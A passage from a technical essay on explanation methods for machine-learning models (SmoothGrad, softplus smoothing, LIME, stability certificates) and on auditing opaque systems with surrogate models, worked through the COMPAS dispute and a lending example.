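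The result can still be wrong about f. For the single ReLU unit at x = −0.1 with σ = 0.1, the slope of f is zero, but the average slope is 0.16 because 16% of the noisy copies land above the kink. The average slope does correctly indicate that a large enough increase in x will change the output.

Using a finite number of copies also introduces random error. With 50 copies, the error in the average is about a seventh of the spread between copies. If the slopes for a pixel typically vary by ten times their average, the error is still 1.4 times that average, so the map can contain noise from the random sampling.

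Adding noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. Half of the noisy copies of a black pixel, for example, are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the remaining static to such copies. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps every copy within the valid range, but the noise is then no longer Gaussian, and the average is no longer exactly the gradient of f_σ.

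### Replacing the network's units with smoother ones

Another method smooths the network's units instead of its input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, after finding that they could make an explanation show almost anything. They made a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog. The network's output stayed nearly the same, but the explanation looked like the one for a photograph of a cat. They made similar changes to 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the predicted class never changed.

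Their remedy is to compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which a smooth function, softplus, replaces every ReLU:

softplus(t) = (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βt))

A large β gives a curve close to a ReLU, and a small β rounds off the kink. Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast the gradient's direction can change between inputs with the same output. The limit is proportional to β, so a smaller β makes explanations harder to manipulate. They find that a β of around one works well. The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs both for each of its 10 to 50 copies of the input.

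Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that, for a network with a single unit, softplus gives the same gradient as SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise. If the unit's weight vector has length 1, the noise size is about 1.7/β. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, though the two methods' maps look similar there. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image, and that noise passes through all the layers, so the units' inputs vary together. Softplus averages over noise at each unit separately and passes on only the average, so in a deep network the two methods explain different surrogates.

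The softplus copy's outputs also differ from the original's. The difference at a single unit is largest at t = 0, where a ReLU outputs zero and softplus outputs (log 2)/β, or 0.69 for β = 1. The difference can grow with depth; *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) calculates that a chain of n softplus units with an input of zero outputs log(n + 1)/β, which is 2.4 for ten units and β = 1. Subtracting (log 2)/β from every unit's output corrects the result for an input of zero, but not for other inputs. According to *Curvature Tuning* (2025), smoothing the units of a very deep network shifts its decision boundary in a way that only retraining can undo.

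The copy may therefore assign the image a different class than the deployed model does. Comparing the two labels takes one extra pass. If they differ, the explanation is for an answer that the user never received. An operator can avoid the problem by training and deploying a network with smooth units, so that the explanation and the answer come from the same function.

Changing a network to explain it is still common. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) criticises a 2024 method of explaining CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP's attention layers each contain several "heads" that combine information in different ways. The method merges the heads into one in the last layer of the image half and the last eight layers of the text half, and the explanation of this altered model is presented as an explanation of CLIP. Cui and Fan work on competing methods, but their objection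 is sound, since different heads can do different jobs.

### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model near one input. LIME needs only the deployed model's outputs, so it also works when the internals are secret.

Suppose that a spam filter f gives a message a score of 0.9 if it contains both "free" and "prize", and 0.1 otherwise. To explain the score of a message that contains both words, LIME does the following:

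1. It makes altered copies of the message by deleting words.
2. It runs f on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller for copies that differ more from the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the scores by minimising the weighted average of the squared errors, usually with a penalty or limit on the number of words the formula may use.

The table shows the four possible copies, with a weight that halves for each deleted word and no penalty.

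| Words left in | Score from f | Weight | Score from the fitted formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| "free" only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| "prize" only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.26 |

The formula gives each word an attribution of 0.53. Weighting all four copies equally would give 0.40. The attribution would approach 0.80, the actual drop in the score when one word is deleted, if copies with one deletion had little weight compared with the original and copies with two deletions had almost no weight compared with the others. Each number is the correct slope for its weights. Under any weights, the formula cannot represent the filter's need for both words, because a linear formula can only add up separate effects.

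A longer message has too many possible copies for LIME to try them all, so it uses a random sample, and two runs on the same message can give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting process adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### How the methods are related

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME converge to the same explanation. Their version, C-LIME, is for inputs that are continuous numbers. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, gives every copy equal weight and fits a linear formula without a penalty. As the number of copies grows, both methods give input i the attribution

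cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the whole input, aᵢ is its i-th number, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. This is the usual formula for the slope of a fitted line.

For example, the slope of f(x) = x³ at x = 0 is zero. But with σ = 0.5, both methods give 3σ², or 0.75, which is the slope of the line that best fits the curve over this neighbourhood.

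C-LIME therefore also explains f_σ. It doesn't need access to gradients, but it may need more copies than SmoothGrad. The number of copies that Agarwal and colleagues prove sufficient grows slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments.

"Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations" states that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation in expectation for every function, but its proof uses Stein's lemma, which doesn't apply to functions that jump. Suppose a lender's decision tree outputs 0 for incomes below £50,000 and 1 above, and an applicant earns £45,000. With σ = £10,000, C-LIME gives a slope of 0.035 per £1,000. SmoothGrad gives zero however many noisy copies of the input it averages, because the tree's slope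 is zero on both sides of the jump. C-LIME correctly shows that income matters, but it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular raise. Its slope predicts that £5,000 more would add 0.18 to the score, but any smaller raise leaves the score at 0 and any larger one lifts it to 1.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that nearby inputs get similar explanations, but their constant is too small. They state that the explanation changes by at most L/(2σ) per unit of distance, where L is the steepest slope of f. For f(x) = |x|, L is 1, so the limit would be 0.5/σ, but the slope of the smoothed function changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero. The larger limit of L/σ in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* is correct.

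*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the comparison to eight methods. It shows that each method fits a linear model to f near the input, and that the methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether they match f's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Gaussian noise with σ approaching zero | slopes |
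| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of size σ | slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise of size σ | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | multiplies the whole input by a number close to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | switches features off, with more weight on small changes | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with weights from game theory | outputs |
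| Occlusion | switches single features | outputs |

They then prove that no method fits best in every neighbourhood. Let D be the lowest maximum error among the simple models a method may choose from. Each of these models has an error of at least D at some input, so any explanation does at least that badly in a neighbourhood containing that input. If f(x) = |x| for x between −1 and 1, the best straight line is the constant 0.5, and D is 0.5. The line g(x) = x fits perfectly around x = 0.5 but is off by 2 at x = −1.

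The theorem is almost a restatement of the definition of D, and the bad neighbourhood may be far from any input that matters to the user. But the theorem does show that no explanation is best for all purposes, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states which neighbourhood it describes.

Methods can disagree even when f is linear, so that a linear model can fit it perfectly. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give 2, which is the effect of raising x by one. The other five methods give 6, which is the effect of having x at 3 instead of 0. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's own weights when the inputs are continuous, and methods that switch features off when the inputs are binary.

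They also tested the methods on neural networks, including one that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change only a little. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Which methods do best therefore depends on how the tester alters the features.

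### Tests against real models

The evidence in *SmoothGrad* is visual. Its maps looked more coherent than plain gradient maps and integrated gradients in a random sample of 200 images, but a map can look coherent without showing what the network uses.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels a method highlights carry information. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a uniform colour in every training and test image, then trained new networks on the altered images. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They repeated this for 18 methods on three image collections, training five networks each time.

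Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on, not from lost information.

SmoothGrad with 15 copies did worse than a single gradient, which did no better than a random ranking. Two variants, one that averages the squared gradients and one (VarGrad) that uses their variance, did far better than random.

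The average of the squared slopes equals the square of their average plus their variance. SmoothGrad keeps only the average, VarGrad keeps only the variance, and the squared version keeps both. VarGrad and the squared version, the two successful variants, therefore use the fluctuations of f's slopes, which the gradient of f_σ leaves out. Those fluctuations apparently help to locate informative pixels, although both variants also discard the sign of each slope, which may matter too.

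This test also relies on a surrogate, because the retrained network is not the network that the method explained. Suppose that each image contains the same clue on the left and on the right, and f uses only the left one, so a correct explanation highlights the left clue. After that clue is removed, a new network learns to use the right one, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that information can be redundant but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can give a new network extra clues. The results are therefore better evidence about which pixels contain information than about which pixels f uses.

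Local fidelity can be tested on the deployed model f itself. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) compared the fitted formula's outputs with f's on 50,000 artificial inputs around each input being explained. It tested LIME, which samples widely but gives distant samples less weight; LEMON, a variant that samples only within the neighbourhood; and HF-LIME, the paper's own method, which samples like LEMON but fits lines that can bend. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicted probability for a neural network that classifies wines from 13 measurements.

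| Width of the neighbourhood | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

A constant prediction of 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, and LIME's error at its default width was only just below that limit. Shrestha and colleagues point out that this width is too large to count as local.

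Across all tests, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's, and LEMON's was 47% lower. LEMON also fits straight lines, so much of LIME's error comes from where it samples, not from the straight line. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, because the test inputs came from the same neighbourhood that the other two methods sampled for fitting. Still, the error in matching f's outputs is worth publishing with any local explanation. A low error cannot guarantee that the slopes are right, since a small, fast wave in f can change the slope drastically while barely changing the output.

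All these tests assume that the model's owner is not trying to manipulate the explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that an owner can make both methods produce misleading ones.

### When the smoothed explanation is the right one

*SmoothGrad* defends averaging on the grounds that the fine variation in a network's slopes may be essentially meaningless. This is a good argument for questions like the loan applicant's, which are about a raise of a specific size. The slope of a smoothed score answers such questions better than the exact slope, as long as the noise is about as large as the raise.

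The argument for smoothing doesn't work for questions about attacks. With the gradient method, the map that made a dog look like a cat was the true gradient of the deployed network at the altered image. Smoothing restored a map like the original, which a doctor reading a scan would want. But finding which pixels an attacker could exploit requires the steep, fine-scale slopes that smoothing removes.

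For images, random noise also differs from the changes people usually ask about. Noise at 15% of the pixel range moves an ImageNet image a distance of about 58, whereas a user is more likely to ask what would happen if something covered the gazelle's horns. A network trained only on clean images may also no longer recognise a gazelle in the noisy copies, and the average gradient would then explain the behaviour of a failing network. An analyst can easily check for this by counting how many noisy copies keep the original label, since computing the gradients already requires running f on every copy.

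*SmoothGrad* reports that training on noisy images produces cleaner maps even without averaging. An operator who deploys such a network gets a readable map of the deployed model's own gradient.

### Certificates for explanations

Some explanations are sets of features, such as the quarter of an image with the highest attributions. To test one, an analyst blanks out the rest of the image and checks that the prediction stays the same. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) describes a network that labelled a photograph "goldfish" and kept that label when shown only the quarter with the highest attributions. Adding back one square patch changed the label to "axolotl".

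Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if adding more features never changes the prediction. Their images have 64 patches, so an explanation with 16 patches leaves 48 that could be added, in 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) combinations. That is too many to check, so they smooth the model. Multiplicative smoothing keeps each patch with probability λ, blanks out the rest, and averages the network's scores over many copies of the image masked this way.

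Adding one patch to the image can affect a copy only if that copy keeps the patch, which happens with probability λ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so each added patch moves the average score by at most λ. This makes λ a Lipschitz constant for added patches, so the prediction is certain to stay the same as long as the number of added patches is below

margin/(2λ)

With λ = 1/8 and a margin of 0.8, the limit is 3.2, so the certificate covers any three added patches. The margin can't exceed 1, so a certificate for even one patch requires λ to be at most 1/2.

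The proof allows the choices for different patches to depend on one another, so Xue and colleagues build a set of only 64 masks in which each patch appears with the right frequency. Averaging over all 64 gives the smoothed score exactly, so their certificates, unlike those of Cohen and colleagues, have no error probability.

Accuracy falls as λ shrinks, especially for ResNet-50. The certificates are also conservative, since a direct search often found no addition to an explanation, up to half the image in size, that changed the smoothed model's answer.

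As with other smoothing methods, the certificate covers the smoothed model, not f. Suppose f outputs "axolotl" for an image with 17 visible patches. If each copy keeps each patch independently with probability λ = 1/4, it keeps all 17 with a probability of about 1 in 17 billion. Changing f's output on that image would therefore hardly change the smoothed score, so one cannot infer f's output from the score.

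#### Sampling the deployed model instead

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the smoothing and test f directly. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave f's prediction unchanged. To estimate it, they choose N additions at random, run f on each one and count how often the prediction stays the same. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

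N ≥ log(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this gives log(20)/0.02, or 150 runs. For ε = δ = 0.01, it gives about 26,500. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of features.

If every sampled addition keeps the prediction, fewer runs are enough for a useful statement. After 22 successes out of 22, an analyst can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions change the answer. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying "hard" stability, but it still only bounds the rate at which additions change the answer. The same calculation bounds a model's rate of harm from the 299 harmless responses.

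They tested three image networks on 2,000 ImageNet images and a language model on 10,653 items from collections of tweets. For the image networks, explanations from LIME and SHAP (the method that KernelSHAP approximates) had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all the methods did better than randomly chosen patches. For the language model, the differences between methods were less clear.

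Estimates of the stability rate stayed informative when many features were added, while certificates from multiplicative smoothing cover at most 1/(2λ) added features. A smoothing certificate covers every addition within that limit but applies to the smoothed model, whereas the stability rate describes the deployed model and covers most additions.

Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate without much loss of accuracy, particularly for transformers. To get that benefit, an operator has to deploy the smoothed model, which used 32 copies of each input in their stability tests.

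An explanation can be stable under most additions of patches and still be easy to discredit. Jin and colleagues use images with 196 patches, and an explanation includes 49 of them, leaving 147 that could be added. Suppose the prediction changes if and only if one particular patch among the 147 is added. Only 2% of the possible additions of up to three patches include it, so the stability rate is 98%. An analyst who tested 150 random additions would expect about three label changes and would have a 5% chance of seeing none. Someone who wanted to discredit the explanation would need to add only that patch. Jin and colleagues accept that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

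For very small additions, however, an analyst can check every case on the deployed model. Adding each of the 147 patches separately shows for certain whether any single patch changes the prediction, and it takes 147 runs, fewer than the 150 in the random sample. Checking every pair takes another 10,731 runs, which is feasible for an important decision. Checking every set of three takes 518,665 more, so most analysts would have to go back to sampling.

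## Audits made through a simple model fitted to the whole system

LIME fits a simple model to a system's outputs near one input. An auditor who wants to understand the whole system can instead fit one simple model, called a global surrogate, to its outputs on all kinds of inputs.

Suppose a lender uses a model f to decide loan applications. An auditor runs f on 10,000 applications and fits a surrogate g (a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear formula) to predict f's decisions. The auditor then measures fidelity, which is how closely g's predictions match f's decisions, on applications not used in the fitting. If fidelity is high, the auditor treats g as a description of f. For example, if g splits applicants by postcode, the auditor concludes that the lender uses postcode.

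High fidelity supports claims about how often the lender refuses people, but it gives much less support to the claim about postcode, which is explanatory. Many auditors also can't query the system. They have a table of past cases with the system's scores, and the table often lacks some of the inputs the system used.

### Two claims about COMPAS

The best-known dispute over such an audit concerns COMPAS, a set of risk scores used in American criminal justice. Its developer, Northpointe, collects 137 items of information about each defendant and keeps the exact calculation secret. The general score runs from 1 to 10 and predicts whether the defendant will commit a new offence within two years.

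In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* made two claims about race and COMPAS scores, only one of which needed a surrogate model. ProPublica had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records.

For the other claim, about errors, ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new offence and compared that prediction with what each defendant did over the next two years.

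| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a score of 5 or more | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Share of reoffenders with a score below 5 | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of those with a score of 5 or more who reoffended | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Surrogate error can't affect these figures, because they are counts of COMPAS's own outputs. They do contain some errors, as ProPublica found scores wrongly matched to criminal records in 3.75% of the 400 cases it checked.

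Northpointe rejected the charge of bias and used a different definition of fairness, under which a high score should mean the same risk in both groups. The figures in the last row of the table come close to meeting that definition. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. This part of the argument is about which rates matter, which people can debate without knowing the formula.

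ProPublica's second claim was that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after controlling for age, sex, earlier offences and later reoffending. This figure came from a surrogate, a logistic regression that ProPublica fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. A logistic regression adds up a contribution from each input and converts the total into a probability.

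The 45% difference applies to one type of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no earlier offences and no new offence in the next two years. The fitted formula gives him a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 25.9% chance if he is black, which is 45% higher. If he has ten earlier offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only 10%.

### How a mistake about age can look like an effect of race

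In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued that ProPublica's conclusion about race was invalid because its surrogate model handled age wrongly.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum in which each year of age subtracts a fixed amount. Rudin and colleagues checked this by looking at the lowest score at each age. The people with those scores should have no criminal record and no other risk factors, so their scores should differ only because of age. If the guide were right, those scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

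They lie on a bent one. In Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint of the same paper, the lowest general score falls by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 until 50 and by 0.021 after that. (These are raw points, before Northpointe converts the score to the 1-to-10 scale.)

The median age in the Broward data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If a surrogate has the wrong curve for age, it can fit some of the age effect that the curve misses by giving weight to race.

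ProPublica used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so the preprint is wrong to describe its mistake as assuming a straight line for age. The published version says only that ProPublica assumed a specific form. The objection still applies, because the bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, while the fitted curve puts them 0.74 points apart. A black defendant of 30 and a white defendant of 35 would differ by 0.22 points from age alone, and the banded formula can only attribute that gap to something else.

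Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from every score and trained four kinds of model to predict what remained, with and without race as an input. The best model's typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, and the other three also did only slightly better with race. The researchers concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

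The word "necessarily" matters because error can change little even when the effect is sizeable. Suppose half of the defendants are black, race is unrelated to the other inputs, and black defendants score Δ points higher than others with the same inputs. Leaving race out then adds Δ²/4 to the average squared error. An increase from 0.506 to 0.520 corresponds to a Δ of about 0.24, and the other three models give about 0.2. For a young defendant, a difference of that size has the same effect on the score as being about four years younger.

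Such a gap wouldn't prove that COMPAS uses race either. The general score also uses 22 items about education, work and drug use, and the auditors had none of them. One is about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. If the answers differ by race, a surrogate that lacks those answers will use race in their place.

### The replies

Northpointe replied that its guide was an informal description for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered that the guide contains an equation, and took the reply as a sign that the formula probably does transform age. On this point the surrogate seems to have led to a correct conclusion about the real system.

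Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history. Their earlier finding that the general score depended only weakly on criminal history may therefore have come partly from counting charges.

Rudin and colleagues argue in the preprint that ProPublica's comparison of error rates is also invalid, because it ignores age. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, so a rule that doesn't use race can still produce a gap. The gap for COMPAS was larger, at 21 points. The age rule is relevant to what caused the gap and whether it is unfair, but ProPublica's error counts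 are still correct.

Researchers have not settled what COMPAS scores depend on. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. They assume that COMPAS adds up separate contributions from each input, and that only the two age variables can lower a score. Jurisdictions have continued to use the system, including at the New Mexico jail studied in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.

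### Comparing the scores with what happened

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit for when the auditor has past scores and outcomes but can't query the system. The auditor trains two transparent models on the same cases. The mimic model predicts the system's scores, and the outcome model predicts what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

Both models are sums of one curve per input, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs. The auditor can therefore subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic model's. A positive difference at age 30 suggests that the system treats 30-year-olds as riskier than they turned out to be. The subtraction makes sense only if scores and outcomes are on comparable scales, so Tan and colleagues first rescale any score that doesn't rise in proportion to the measured risk.

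The mimic model was tested on two systems whose inputs were known. One was a published score for police stops in New York, which adds three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. Given 126,457 stops and 40 possible inputs, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The mimic model received 16 inputs and gave weight only to the eight that the police said they used, which did not include race or sex.

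COMPAS was much harder to imitate. The table gives the typical error in predicting its 1-to-10 score.

| Type of surrogate | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Linear formula | 2.11 |
| Sum of curves | 2.01 |
| Sum of curves with pairs of inputs | 2.00 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 2.02 |

If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing 5.5 would give a typical error of 2.9. An error of two points can turn a low score into a medium one. Adding 3,000 more defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem.

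The COMPAS mimic model gave black defendants and women a higher risk than the outcome model did, and white defendants and men a lower one. The number of earlier offences had a similar effect on risk in both models. For defendants aged 18 and 19, the mimic model gave a low risk even though the outcomes showed a high one.

That last finding conflicts with results from other surrogates for COMPAS. In Rudin and colleagues' age curve, the youngest defendants get the highest scores. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin fitted their own model to the violence score, attributed roughly 60% of it to age, and found that average scores fall sharply between 18 and 30. Tan and colleagues caution that only 3% of their cases involved people aged 18 to 20. Rudin and colleagues object to both other models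 because inputs missing from the data may be correlated with age, which would distort the age curve.

#### A test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. Suppose a lender's score uses savings, which help to predict default, but the auditor's table doesn't include them. The model fitted to the lender's scores and the model fitted to actual defaults will then both tend to make large errors on applicants with unusual savings. A positive correlation between the two models' errors is therefore a sign that an important input is missing.

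For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the two police scores and for Lending Club, an online lender, every interval on three measures of correlation lay between −0.03 and 0.03. Tan and colleagues conclude that the COMPAS data probably lack key inputs, which is consistent with the 22 items missing from the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues.

The test can't detect every missing input. If the lender penalised applicants for something unrelated to default, leaving it out would increase the mimic model's errors but not the outcome model's, and the correlation could stay at zero. An auditor looking for discrimination would especially want to find such an input.

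### A close imitation that misses what makes the network accurate

Poor fidelity is a visible warning to the auditor. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied whether surrogates with high fidelity also captured what made a network accurate. The study used R², the share of the variation in a set of numbers that a model's predictions account for.

Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched those predictions with a fidelity of 0.92, but it was much worse than the network at predicting actual costs.

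| Model | R² on actual costs |
| --- | --- |
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network's predictions | 0.67 |

Part of this result is unavoidable, because the best possible linear formula for actual costs scores 0.78, and no linear surrogate can score higher on the same data, however closely it follows the network. Whatever raises the network's score from 0.78 to 0.87 must lie in the 8% of its variation that the surrogate fails to reproduce. The surrogate therefore can't show an auditor why the company pays for a network instead of using a simple formula.

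The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is more surprising. If all three figures describe the same people and both formulas are the best linear fits, the difference of 0.11 must come from the network's own errors, which total only 0.13. A simple linear correction would then raise the network from 0.87 to 0.98. Either the network was poorly trained or the fitting and testing conditions differed. Other high-fidelity surrogates may therefore lose less accuracy.

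Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth. This similar fidelity did not reveal that the surrogate predicted real prices worse than the network in the middle range (a typical error of 0.72 compared with 0.52) but better in the richest tenth (0.84 compared with 0.93).

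That is a problem for anyone who uses a surrogate to learn about house prices. It matters less to an auditor, who is studying the network itself, including its mistakes.

### Equally faithful surrogates with different reasons

An auditor has a problem when several surrogates fit the system equally well. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the "Rashomon effect", in which many models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. The same can happen with surrogates, which predict another model's output.

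Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have a low income and live in one particular district. The table shows 1,000 applicants and two surrogates that each use a single rule.

| Applicants | Number | Lender's model | Income rule | District rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, in the district | 280 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Low income, elsewhere | 20 | accepts | refuses | accepts |
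| Higher income, in the district | 20 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Higher income, elsewhere | 680 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Each rule gives a different decision from the lender's for 20 of the 1,000 applicants, so both have a fidelity of 98%. The income rule looks like ordinary credit assessment, and the district rule looks like discrimination against a neighbourhood. The two rules differ on only 40 applicants, because income and district almost always go together. An audited company that chooses its own surrogate can therefore publish the most flattering of several equally faithful ones.

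Here a tree with two splits would match the lender exactly. A real system may have dozens of correlated inputs, and the auditor may have only some of them. For example, the COMPAS models with and without race had nearly equal errors but suggest different accounts of the system. Instead of choosing one surrogate, an auditor can report how much the dependence on an input varies across all the surrogates that fit well. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Fisher and others, who considered every model of a certain type that approximates COMPAS well and found the ones that depend most and least on race. If the lowest value in that range is well above zero, the conclusion holds whichever of these surrogates the auditor chooses, though missing inputs could still change it.

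### What an auditor should report

An auditor should report fidelity separately for each group that the conclusions mention, rather than as a single figure. The fidelity of Eshbaugh's housing surrogate was about 0.65 in the middle range but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth of areas. Reporting only the first figure would have misled readers about homes in the poorest areas.

The audit's inputs should come from the population that the system serves. Northpointe adjusts the 1-to-10 COMPAS score to a local population, so the same answers could produce different scores in two counties. A surrogate fitted in Broward may therefore be wrong elsewhere. The auditor also has to name the measure of fidelity, because the field has no standard one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found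 no agreed procedure.

Each conclusion needs its own test on the deployed system. To check a claim about error rates, the auditor can count errors in the system's real outputs, as ProPublica did. To check a claim about dependence, the auditor can change one input and run the system again. In the lending example, changing a low-income applicant's record to place them outside the district changes the answer from refusal to acceptance. The system therefore depends on district, which the income rule would have missed despite its 98% fidelity. Raising the same applicant's income instead also changes the answer, so the district rule is incomplete too.

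Changing one input doesn't reveal every kind of dependence. COMPAS has no published input for race, so an auditor may have no such input to change. Any effect of race would then come through questions whose answers differ between racial groups. The auditor would have to vary those answers, or compare real scores between people who differ in them. An auditor who can't query the system or obtain its inputs should present a claim about dependence as a hypothesis.

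### Replacing the system, or using the surrogate for leads

Rudin and colleagues think that courts should avoid the problem by using an interpretable model. They cite several studies in which simple models built on age and criminal history predicted reoffending as accurately as complex ones. One model predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can read and criticise that rule directly, without relying on a surrogate whose conclusions might not hold for the deployed model.

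An interpretable model also lets people check their own scores. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He found the error but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he didn't have the formula. A surrogate with a typical error of two points out of ten would have helped him little.

Their argument is strong where a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, which seems to be the case for reoffending. In Eshbaugh's insurance data the network was more accurate than a linear formula, although other interpretable models might have matched the network. Transparency doesn't make a model fair, as the ten-point gap for the age rule shows, but it lets people see where the gap comes from. An outside auditor usually can't replace the system.

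Tan and colleagues make a more modest case for surrogates. Many audits test only one or two features chosen in advance, such as race, and so miss problems that nobody suspected. A transparent surrogate shows every input at once. At Lending Club, for example, having a mortgage in 2007 and 2008 raised the real risk of default much more than it raised the lender's risk score. This could mean the lender was slow to update its model during the housing crisis. Tan and colleagues treat such differences as things to check, since each has several possible explanations.

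The mimic model suggested that COMPAS overstated women's risk, but it imitated COMPAS poorly, and only 19% of the defendants were women. This finding could be checked against the real scores, which ProPublica had already analyzed. Among defendants that COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. Northpointe offers a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

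## Distilled students and open models that stand in for closed ones

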